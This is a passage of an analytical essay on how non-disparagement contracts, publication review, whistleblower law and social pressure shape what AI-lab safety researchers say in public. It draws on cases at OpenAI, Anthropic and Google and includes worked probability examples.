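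Much of what outsiders learned that May started with Kokotajlo's refusal. Everyone who signed had promised to keep the terms secret, so only those who had refused could freely describe the agreement. Kokotajlo was the one who said publicly what refusing would cost. He was probably not the first person to refuse, although some commentators said he was. A few other former employees have said they are not under the agreement, either because they didn't sign it or because OpenAI never offered it to them.

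It is easy to be too hard on the people who signed. One forum commenter asked whether readers would pay millions of dollars for the right to be more critical on Twitter, where hardly anyone would care. Refusing looks like a terrible bargain for any one person, because she bears the whole loss while whatever the public gains from her freedom to speak is spread over everybody. If two hundred people each reason this way, the public loses two hundred possible critics, which is worth far more to the company than any single signature.

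Safety researchers have stronger reasons than most people to refuse such an agreement, because they took the job partly to warn others about danger. The agreement had not changed Kokotajlo's beliefs, and a large sum of money did not determine what he would say. But he is one unusually stubborn person, so his case is not good evidence that the threat was weak.

### Agreements from before 2023

Vaniver wrote in August 2022 that people had signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, but readers had no way to check this at the time. The exit letter and release described above date from 2024, so they can't show what people had signed by 2022. Kwon's message to staff is better evidence, since it dates the threat to equity to 2019.

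Former employees supplied most of the remaining information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the end of May 2024, listed more than 500 people who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement and asked those who were not bound by one to say so. It traced the lifelong agreements back to at least 2017. In the discussion of the post, someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 confirmed that their exit agreement had contained a non-disparagement clause. The agreement did not threaten to take away equity, because OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and the employee had none.

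Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, reported signing "the secret general release" when she left OpenAI. By 2022 she was already building the evaluation team that became METR, so her agreement must predate 2023. Piper said in the same discussion that people who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get the release email, but that those she knew of could get released by asking.

Vaniver was right that the agreements existed. Another user asked in 2022 whether everyone at OpenAI had to sign one, and apparently not everyone did. Remco Zwetsloot, who left in 2018, and Geoffrey Irving both said they hadn't signed, and Piper took Irving's case as some evidence that OpenAI had not used the agreements uniformly.

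The exception for mutual agreements probably matters most for the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Piper thought it likely that Anthropic's leaders had mutual agreements with OpenAI, which the 2024 release wouldn't cover. If Piper is right, the founders may have had a contractual reason for their restraint, which outsiders have sometimes treated as a sign that the disagreement behind the split was mild.

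The list also included people who by 2024 worked for the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, though it didn't establish that any of them had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that it is hard to trust someone to evaluate or regulate a lab if they are legally barred from criticising it. Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements until shortly before, replied that people in such jobs already avoid criticising companies so as not to look partisan, and that several of those jobs require people to give up lab equity. He soon conceded that he had put this too strongly and that the agreements had been highly inappropriate.

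Another participant wanted evidence that the agreement had influenced a particular statement before calling anyone's conduct a breach of trust. An example would be an official who said something bland about OpenAI while knowing something bad that no ordinary confidentiality duty covered. That standard is fair for accusing a person but poor for deciding who should hold the job, because an official who is holding back looks the same as one who would have said nothing anyway.

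### Anthropic's agreements

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had done something similar. He was confident, from private information, that it had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He didn't know of any threats to vested equity. A former employee who had left in June 2023 and a current employee replied that they weren't under any such agreement. Their replies don't contradict Habryka's claim, since he had said only that some people were.

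Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company that it had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

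Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of clearly forbade people to mention them. A former Anthropic employee then confirmed having signed one that was very explicit about this, and couldn't see how anyone might misread it. McCandlish replied that everyone could now talk about having signed a non-disparagement agreement, whatever the agreement said, and that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered confidential ones.

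The former employee guessed that McCandlish hadn't known about the secrecy clauses, much the same explanation Altman had given. That may well be true. But the company's first account was wrong on the point that mattered most to outsiders, and it took someone who had signed to correct it.

Anthropic's withdrawal was also narrower at first than it sounded. McCandlish promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and readers asked whether Anthropic would still enforce them against everyone else. The former employee later reported being released from the whole agreement. Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements. A reader complained that the company should have disclosed all this in May, when the OpenAI story broke, but had waited until Habryka forced it to. By Anthropic's own dates, it began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI wrote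 to its former staff.

The two companies' agreements put very different amounts of pressure on the person signing. Severance is money the employee doesn't have yet, and employers mostly offer it to people they have dismissed. A researcher earning $300,000 a year who turns down three months' severance gives up $75,000. At OpenAI, a researcher with $2 million in vested equity stood to lose all of it, even though she had already earned it.

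A startup founder defended Anthropic by pointing out that severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause. He argued that dismissed employees often know only part of the reason for their dismissal, and that the company can't answer them in public without risking a lawsuit or revealing something about a colleague. This is a decent argument for a promise not to complain about the dismissal, but it doesn't explain why the same person should be barred, three years later, from criticising a safety plan the company has just published.

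### What silence tells outsiders

These agreements did their damage mainly by making silence uninformative. The effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers.

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and waits to see whether a well-informed former researcher criticises it. The chance that she says nothing is 90 percent if the lab is safe and 30 percent if it is unsafe. Across 1,000 labs of each kind, the researcher would stay silent about 900 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones. Her silence should therefore raise the outsider's confidence that the lab is safe from 50 to 75 percent (900 of 1,200).

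If all these researchers instead had a contract that punishes criticism, silence would be 97 percent likely at a safe lab and 90 percent likely at an unsafe one. The silent cases would then be 970 safe labs and 900 unsafe ones, so the outsider's confidence that the lab is safe should be 970 / 1,870, or about 52 percent. He learns almost nothing from her silence. Even if ten researchers with such contracts all stayed silent, each deciding independently, his confidence should only reach about 68 percent, less than he would get from one silent researcher who was free to speak.

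He can make this correction only if he knows about the contract, which is why the secrecy clause was worse than the ban on criticism alone. If he doesn't know, he will go on treating each silent lab as 75 percent likely to be safe, and will expect about 470 of the 1,870 silent labs to be unsafe when the real number is 900.

Secrecy also hurts labs that have no such contracts. An outsider who thinks there is an even chance of a hidden gag contract should be about 61 percent confident after hearing nothing, so an honest lab gets much less credit for its former staff's silence than it deserves. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that everyone who is free to speak say so publicly. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, people can infer that she may still be bound. But most former employees don't enjoy making public statements about their contracts,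 and Piper wasn't surprised that so few had.

The result depends heavily on the guess that only 30 percent of researchers from an unsafe lab would stay silent without a gag. Barnes's account suggests the real figure is much higher. She couldn't recall worrying about a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI, and she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably affected her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises. Yet she said she and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a few trusted people.

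She gave other reasons for this. Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside the lab. Labs can also retaliate informally, for example by losing interest in a joint project or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And researchers want to be seen as neutral experts. If such pressures keep 80 percent of researchers from unsafe labs quiet, silence should raise confidence in a lab's safety only to about 53 percent, even without non-disparagement clauses. Dropping the clauses was clearly right, but on these numbers it would hardly have helped outsiders judge a lab's safety.

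### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured how much speech AI labs' contracts suppress, but economists have come closer for other employers. California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws that stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, and found that reviews became more negative where the laws applied. This suggests that some employers had better reputations because their workers kept quiet.

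That finding is striking because anonymity already gave the reviewers some protection. But the laws came when people everywhere were talking more about harassment, and the comparison with other states can only partly correct for this. The finding also applies only loosely to AI labs, because a harassed worker, like an accountant who sees invented revenue, is surer of her facts than most safety researchers can be.

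Financial firms have used contracts much like OpenAI's. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million. To receive their deferred compensation, departing employees had been required to declare that they hadn't complained to any government agency. As at OpenAI, employees had to give up some freedom to speak in order to receive money for work they had already done.

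A case from the tobacco industry is closer to the worry about AI, because selling cigarettes was legal. In 1995 Jeffrey Wigand, the former head of research at Brown & Williamson, gave CBS an interview about what the company knew about its products, despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. CBS held the interview back for months, partly because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for encouraging him to break the agreement.

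### What confidentiality still forbids

A former employee freed from OpenAI's non-disparagement terms still can't reveal that an unpublished test found something alarming, or that managers overruled the people who ran it. OpenAI's 2024 release barred former employees from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. It defined that information to include strategies, forecasts, staffing, policies and practices, which cover almost everything a safety researcher learns at work.

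Labs have good reasons to want secrecy. A rival could save months by learning how a lab trained its latest model, and foreign intelligence services would want that information too. Some safety results are dangerous to share, such as a description of exactly how testers got a model to help design a pathogen. Staff also need to argue freely. If any internal memo might end up in a newspaper, people will stop writing down their doubts, which would be bad for both safety and the company.

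People who worry about AI have often asked for more secrecy themselves, as Alexander did in 2015. Barnes also had a practical reason to keep her promises, since METR can't evaluate a lab's models unless the lab trusts it with private information. In the discussion of OpenAI's agreements, one participant supported contracts that stop people from spreading ways to make AI more capable but opposed those that stop them from criticising AI companies, which seems the right distinction.

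These arguments justify keeping many details private, but they are a weak defence of hiding that a model failed a test, since knowing this would do little to help a competitor build one. It can be hard to describe the failure convincingly without some of the details, though, and a contract as broad as OpenAI's lets the company decide what staff and former staff may disclose.

In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested a compromise in which a company would mark some of its public statements as ones that employees may dispute. Any employee could anonymously attach a caveat, which the company would have to display beside the statement. Barnes thought this would suit promises to stop development when a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. If a lab made such a promise and no caveat appeared, readers would have a reason to believe it. But an employee with a grudge could cast doubt on a true statement,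 so the lab would need some way to respond to caveats.

### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement, but American ones mostly protect people who report something illegal. If a researcher at a California lab in early 2025 found that the lab's test missed half of the dangerous behaviour it should catch, and the lab released its model anyway, she would have no violation to report, because no law required the test. Neither the state's general whistleblower statute nor the federal law that lets people disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence would protect her, because both require a suspected violation. If she told a newspaper, the lab could fire her and sue.

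The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* urged companies to fill this gap voluntarily. Its signatories wanted labs to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to stop using vested pay as leverage. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for freedom to raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The most contentious request was that labs not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company that agreed to this would let employees decide for themselves when those channels had failed. The signatories made this request because they believed no adequate channel existed yet.

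A month later, news came out that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators, in part by requiring staff to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report a possible violation of securities law.

OpenAI's 2024 release supports some of this complaint but not all of it. An employee who signs it waives any money she might recover if an agency pursues a claim on her behalf. But the release has an exception that lets her give information to any state or federal agency. An employee with a seven-day deadline and no lawyer could easily have missed that exception. The complaint also covered other agreements, including ones people signed when they joined. The SEC doesn't normally confirm investigations, so outsiders can't learn much from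 the lack of an announcement.

California went further with SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026. It protects staff who report that a lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities aren't a crime. Broadly, a catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that ignores its own framework is breaking the law, and staff can report that too. A lab may not use a contract to stop staff from making these reports.

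The researcher with the bad test would therefore be much better off today if she could connect the test to a specific danger. She would not be covered if she only thought the whole industry was moving too fast. The protection is also limited to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who found the same problem by chance might not be covered. It applies to reports to managers, federal authorities or the state's attorney general, who must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. A researcher who goes to the press is still unprotected.

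Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even where no other law applied. Employers could not get people to sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

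Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of its AI Act. The Commission's AI Office opened a channel for tips in November 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk can be a violation. The whistleblower rules also protect people who go to the press under some conditions, such as imminent danger to the public. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip too, but European law probably won't help her if her American employer fires her for it.

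British law is older and in one way more generous, because it protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It has done so since 1999, and it also voids any contract term that would stop them from making a protected report. It covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. But it was written with more familiar hazards in mind, and a tribunal might struggle to assess a researcher's claim that a future AI system could endanger everyone.

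The labs have meanwhile written their own policies. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns, which it says protects employees' right to raise AI safety issues as well as legal ones. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had earlier criticised OpenAI's policy for offering few specific guarantees. It also pointed out that reports went through the legal team, whose job would include defending the company against them.

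Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. AIWI, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that the reporting policy doesn't cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handled under unpublished policies. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

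Some companies supported AIWI's campaign for labs to publish such policies. One company, which The Information didn't name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

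## Publication review, access and self-restraint

Most of what safety researchers want to say in public is in research papers rather than whistleblowing disclosures, and they need their employer's approval to publish those papers. A researcher typically sends her draft to a manager and then to reviewers, who look for trade secrets, security problems and legal trouble. The reviewers can approve the paper, ask for changes, hold it for some months or refuse it. If she rewrites a paragraph to get approval, readers don't see the original version.

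### Review at Google

In 2020 Google added another round of review for what it called sensitive topics. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described the process based on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects including face analysis, self-driving cars, the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services. Google told staff on one page that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

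Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In one, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube, but added that they needn't hide the real challenges. The draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it omits the draft's references to Google's products.

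Another paper described language models reproducing personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Google allowed the finding to be published, but the authors removed a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. A company has an ordinary reason to object to such a passage, because a court could quote it. But removing it left regulators with a technical result and no indication that it might concern them.

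Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the reviewers approved many papers on the subject. But that count excludes projects that researchers never started, and a researcher choosing between two ideas will tend to pick the one that doesn't require consulting lawyers first.

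### Timnit Gebru's departure

The new review became public because of a dispute over a different paper. In the autumn of 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models with some colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, and that the models learned from more internet text than anyone could properly check and picked up the prejudices in it. They also warned that people would mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

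By Gebru's account, Google approved the paper in October and then reversed its decision. In November a manager told her to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it, and wouldn't tell her who had objected. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in the AI division, complaining about how the company treated them. While she was on holiday, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

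Dean gave a different account. He said the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers then decided that it fell below Google's standard because it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted, and Google chose not to meet them. In his account, she resigned and Google only moved up her departure date.

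Both sides agree that Gebru offered to leave if Google refused her conditions, so they disagree about the word "fired" partly because they disagree about whether a conditional offer counts as resigning. The dispute about the review matters more here. Dean's complaint about missing research may have been fair, and any academic referee could have made it. But referees usually ask for additions, and Bender said she was open to making them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was typical, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised a technology it was selling. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

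More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the next month, with Mitchell listed as Shmargaret Shmitchell. The dispute didn't keep the paper's criticism quiet, and it helped make the paper one of the best known in the field. The recommendation paper is probably a more typical example of review, because outsiders would never have noticed the changes if someone hadn't shown Reuters the draft.

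### What softening and dropping can add up to

Medicine has a measurement of selective publication that AI lacks. American drug companies must register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use them to get a drug approved, so the agency knows about trials that never reach a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as though the drug had worked, and three were reported accurately. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51 percent positive.

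Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the dropping and softening of results was due to the companies and how much to authors or journal editors. Drug companies also have more at stake in a single trial than an AI lab has in most papers. Still, dropping and softening results nearly doubled the apparent success rate. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI labs, because no agency has a list of the safety studies the labs began.

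### Later disputes over publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Current and former staff said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo, and that researchers often had to persuade several people before they could publish. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

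In the second case, DeepMind seems to have been avoiding trouble in general, since a company that only wanted to look good would have been glad to publish a rival's weaknesses. That motive is less sinister but not much better for the public, which would like to know about both companies' weaknesses. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. The person also said that the new rules spared researchers months of work on papers that would never be approved.

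At OpenAI, Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI, gave publication limits as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He thought some limits were reasonable at a company, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. Ngo, who was on Brundage's team, says in the discussion of *What just happened?* that he left mainly because the team dissolved, and that he could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research.

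The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world also had to build solutions. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might occur. Kwon's distinction is reasonable as a statement of priorities, but it doesn't explain why a company building solutions can't also publish findings on how large the problem is.

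Brundage worked on policy and Cunningham on economics, so neither case shows OpenAI suppressing a technical safety result. Sam Marks at Anthropic gave the most useful testimony on technical work when he explained in 2026 why he had been publishing less. He said some of the work was a dull application of a known method to Anthropic's own training system, and some would have revealed private details of that system. Some of it also made the models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would "need to fight" with colleagues who cared more about winning the race or worried about speeding up competitors.

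That last reason is awkward because it applies most strongly to safety research that works. If Marks finds a way to stop a model from inventing results, using it would make every lab safer, but Anthropic's customers would also pay for it, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep it private. Marks would like a rule requiring labs to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they then make public, so that he wouldn't have to argue for publishing each paper.

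Researchers sometimes keep work secret for safety reasons rather than to serve a company. MIRI, a nonprofit with no product to protect, decided to keep its research private by default because it feared helping others build dangerous systems, and Ngo praises it for this. It's hard to praise that decision and also condemn DeepMind's embargo outright. It makes more sense to judge a lab by what it withholds. Delaying publication of a new training method by six months does outsiders little harm and may gain some time, but if a lab waits that long to publish evidence that a model already in use is less safe than its rivals, the model could be retired before the evidence comes out.

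### Keeping quiet to keep a hearing

Reviewers can delay only what a researcher submits, and she may decide not to write a criticism at all, for reasons that seem to her entirely about safety.

Suppose a safety researcher thinks her lab should delay a model. She could say so publicly, but the head of research reads her memos and would probably stop if she embarrassed him. This model is worrying but not catastrophic, and the next will be more dangerous, so she writes a memo instead. She loses the argument and stays on good terms with everyone. A year later, when the next model is ready, she sits on the committee that discusses releases. She now has more influence to lose, and the model after that will be more dangerous still, so her reasons for waiting to speak publicly are at least as strong as they were the first time.

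A hypothetical example shows how she could keep waiting forever. Suppose the good her public warning would do doubles each year as the models get more powerful, and each year she has an 80 percent chance of remaining someone whose warning would count. Waiting a year multiplies the warning's expected value by 1.6 (2 × 0.8), so she waits. The next year, the calculation gives the same result. After five years the warning would do 32 times as much good, but there is a 67 percent chance that she has lost her influence without using it. Under this rule, she should speak only when the stakes are growing by less than 25 percent a year, and if the danger is real, that may be after the damage is done.

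A researcher who keeps postponing a public statement could decide in advance what would make her speak, such as a release that goes ahead after a failed test. Otherwise she may never speak, because the next occasion always looks better than the current one.

The numbers leave out whatever her memos achieve in the meantime, which is the only reason to stay quiet. Staff do sometimes get their way. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to report on a dispute that OpenAI's employees won against Greg Brockman, its president. The account begins on June 1 and was published on October 2, so for months outsiders could see neither the pressure nor its success. Because private victories and defeats are hard for outsiders to count, it is difficult for anyone but the researcher to judge whether her silence is achieving anything.

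Private assurances have a similar weakness, because the people who hear them can't easily hold anyone to them. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had stated publicly that he didn't intend Anthropic to advance the most capable AI, the safety community and Anthropic's staff could have responded when the company started doing so.

People outside the labs also hold back criticism to avoid alienating them. In a small example, Ngo strongly downvoted Adam Shimi's 2020 question on LessWrong, which he attributes to fear of alienating OpenAI. He was horrified to find how sycophantic he had been. If he voted when the question was new, he hadn't yet joined OpenAI and had no salary, equity or contract from it. He also went beyond keeping his own criticism private, because a strong downvote on LessWrong makes a post less visible to everyone else.

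This restraint probably grows as the labs hire more of the community. Carlsmith said one downside of so many safety researchers going to Anthropic is that it could affect people's willingness to speak out against that company in particular. A critic who wants nothing from Anthropic may still choose her words carefully if her former housemate, co-author and funder all have friends there. Scholl noticed in 2022 that people were much harsher about OpenAI in private, and social ties like these are one likely reason.

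### Ngo's charge against Christiano

Ngo's clearest example is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that he can find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from those years, only an endorsement of its safety team. But Ngo understands that Christiano objected internally to the strategy of scaling up language models. If so, this was a pure case of the bargain, in which researchers raise objections inside the company but not in public.

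Ngo thinks this did real damage because Christiano was so respected. His predictions about AI were proving accurate, and people counted that in favour of his employer's plans. Ngo grants that hardly anyone criticises their own boss in public. But he sees a problem when someone has a policy of not criticising an employer and outsiders, unaware of the policy, trust the employer because that person seems content. Ngo adds in a footnote that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and that he singled out Christiano because of his influence. He names Leo Gao as one of the few who now do better.

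Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this charge directly, but some evidence supports him. He proposed anonymous employee caveats in February 2018, while he worked at OpenAI. The proposal, which a reader linked in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, doesn't criticize OpenAI, but it does show that he was thinking in public about the problem Ngo describes and wanted a solution that didn't depend on individual courage.

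Christiano's conduct since he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 is stronger evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

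Ngo took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss the AI companies honestly, and resigned from an online workspace that many safety researchers share. Two months later, Christiano gave a podcast interview that counts against this prediction. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their methods for building AI. He thought the labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which could take a year. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he didn't reveal the views of anyone else at OpenAI.

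A director said publicly that his company should stop doing a central part of its business, which is more than most employees of any company ever say. There was also a discouraging precedent from 2023, when Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote an academic paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman complained to her that the paper had harmed OpenAI, and their disagreement contributed to the crisis in which the board fired him and then took him back, and Toner lost her seat.

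The interview doesn't settle what Christiano should have said between 2017 and 2021. A director supervises the managers, who can't dismiss him as they could an employee, and Christiano says he holds no OpenAI equity. He had also signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he confirmed only after his appointment, when a reader asked. That agreement could help explain silence after he left OpenAI, but not before. One reader who had raised this as a concern found his explanation reasonable and trusted him to resign and say why if necessary.

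Readers of the LessWrong version, *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, also discussed Christiano's admission that he was writing more softly because he was a director. One found it absurd to soften his tone just as newspapers were reporting crimes by AI systems. Another thought the disclosure useful because readers could adjust for it. The disclosure partly addresses Ngo's complaint, since readers who know that a writer is holding back are less likely to mistake mildness for approval, but they still have to guess how much stronger the writer's actual view is. A third reader thought the statement was stark by Christiano's standards even after the softening.

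The best short defence of the bargain comes from a commenter in the same discussion, who thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking publicly in exchange for the chance to advise powerful organisations from within, as long as others stay independent and say what they think. The commenter thought Christiano had already given up much of his voice to work for the US government. Someone else asked why people should have to choose, and who else with views like his still spoke publicly. The commenter couldn't name a close substitute. Institutions mostly want people whose opinions already carry weight, so a division of labour like this tends to remove the public voices that outsiders would miss most.

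Whether public restraint is worthwhile depends on what the researcher gets in return. Christiano sits on the board's safety and security committee, which has the formal authority to halt a release, and that is a lot to get for a milder tone. A junior researcher who stops speaking publicly so that a manager will read her memos has made a much worse trade, though both could describe what they did in the same words.

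### Permission agreed in advance

Carlsmith tried to avoid the choice by settling the rules before he joined Anthropic in 2025. He needs the company's approval for public writing about his work there, such as the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated on his upcoming writing about AI.

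Under these terms he can publish an essay arguing that every lab, Anthropic included, is moving too fast, but he needs Anthropic's agreement to publish one saying that the document he works on fails in some important way. This restriction makes sense for the company because his work involves its private plans. It also gives Anthropic control over what he publishes on the subject he knows more about than almost anyone outside the company.

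Carlsmith expected informal and social pressure to remain despite the agreement, along with some friction even where he was free to write. He noted that people read an AI company's employee differently and scrutinise him more, which can make it tempting to avoid a subject altogether. He would also know confidential information and be busy. The informal updates could add to the pressure, since an author may imagine objections to a planned essay while writing it, even if nobody raises any.

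He also worried that taking the job would make people trust Anthropic more than he did, so he put some disagreements on record at the start. For example, he said he might well push harder than the company for AI regulation and speak more explicitly about losing control of AI. This is a good answer to Ngo's point about misplaced trust, and a company loses very little by allowing it.

If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. The condition would be firmer if he had named a number of essays or a list of subjects, because being busy will always partly explain why he wrote less. It is still more than most researchers have offered, and he could ask for these terms because he already had readers and a good job elsewhere. Someone hired straight from a doctorate has neither and will probably accept the standard policy.

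## Do lab researchers believe and say different things because of their jobs?

Suppose safety researchers at a lab give an average estimate of 15 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and similar researchers elsewhere give an average of 30 percent. Co-option could produce that gap, but so could two processes in which the lab doesn't distort anyone's judgement.

If lab researchers are less worried about AI than outside researchers, there are three possible explanations. The first is selection, since people who expect AI to go well are more willing to join a lab, and the most worried staff are more likely to leave. The second is learning, since insiders see unreleased models and unpublished test results, which may be reassuring. The third is that working at a lab may distort people's beliefs. Each explanation predicts something different about whether and how a person's views change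 over time.

| Explanation | Before joining | Soon after joining | After leaving | Can the person name what changed their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already less worried than people who stay away | No change | No change | Nothing changed |
| Learning | As worried as similar outsiders | Moves when they see private evidence, perhaps within weeks | Keeps the new view | Usually, though perhaps not in public |
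| Belief distortion | As worried as similar outsiders | Little change at first, then a slow drift toward colleagues | Drifts back, at least partly | Often not, or names an argument they had long known |

If a researcher were censoring herself, her public estimates would fall when she joined a lab and recover when she left, while her anonymous answers stayed the same.

Outsiders can most easily use the last column, because they only have to ask. But a researcher who learned something from a confidential result can't repeat it. *What just happened?* quotes an account from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in which Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, urged his new colleagues to take language models more seriously. He was relying on his knowledge that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Because he couldn't explicitly say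 so, a colleague could easily have attributed his urgency to OpenAI's culture.

A researcher whose views have drifted can also usually name an argument for the change, since motivated reasoning readily produces them. It helps to ask when she first heard the argument. If she had known it for years but only found it persuasive in her second year at the lab, something other than the argument probably changed.

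Even people without lab jobs struggle to say what would change their minds. A forecasting project published in 2024 brought together people who worried about AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical of it, and looked for questions whose answers might bring their views closer. The organisers expected the answer to the best question to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

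### When it is reasonable to agree with colleagues

A researcher who moves toward the office view can be reasoning well. In the averaging example, the newcomer started at 40 percent and drifted to 20 regardless of what her colleagues knew. Suppose instead that one colleague has run an experiment whose reassuring result was twice as likely if AI is safe as if it leads to catastrophe. Hearing about it should lower her estimate from 40 to 25 percent. If two more colleagues report equally strong results from separate experiments, her estimate should fall to 14 percent and then to 8.

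If all three colleagues are relying on the same experiment, she should stop at 25. If they got their confidence from one another, she should stay at 40, however many of them there are.

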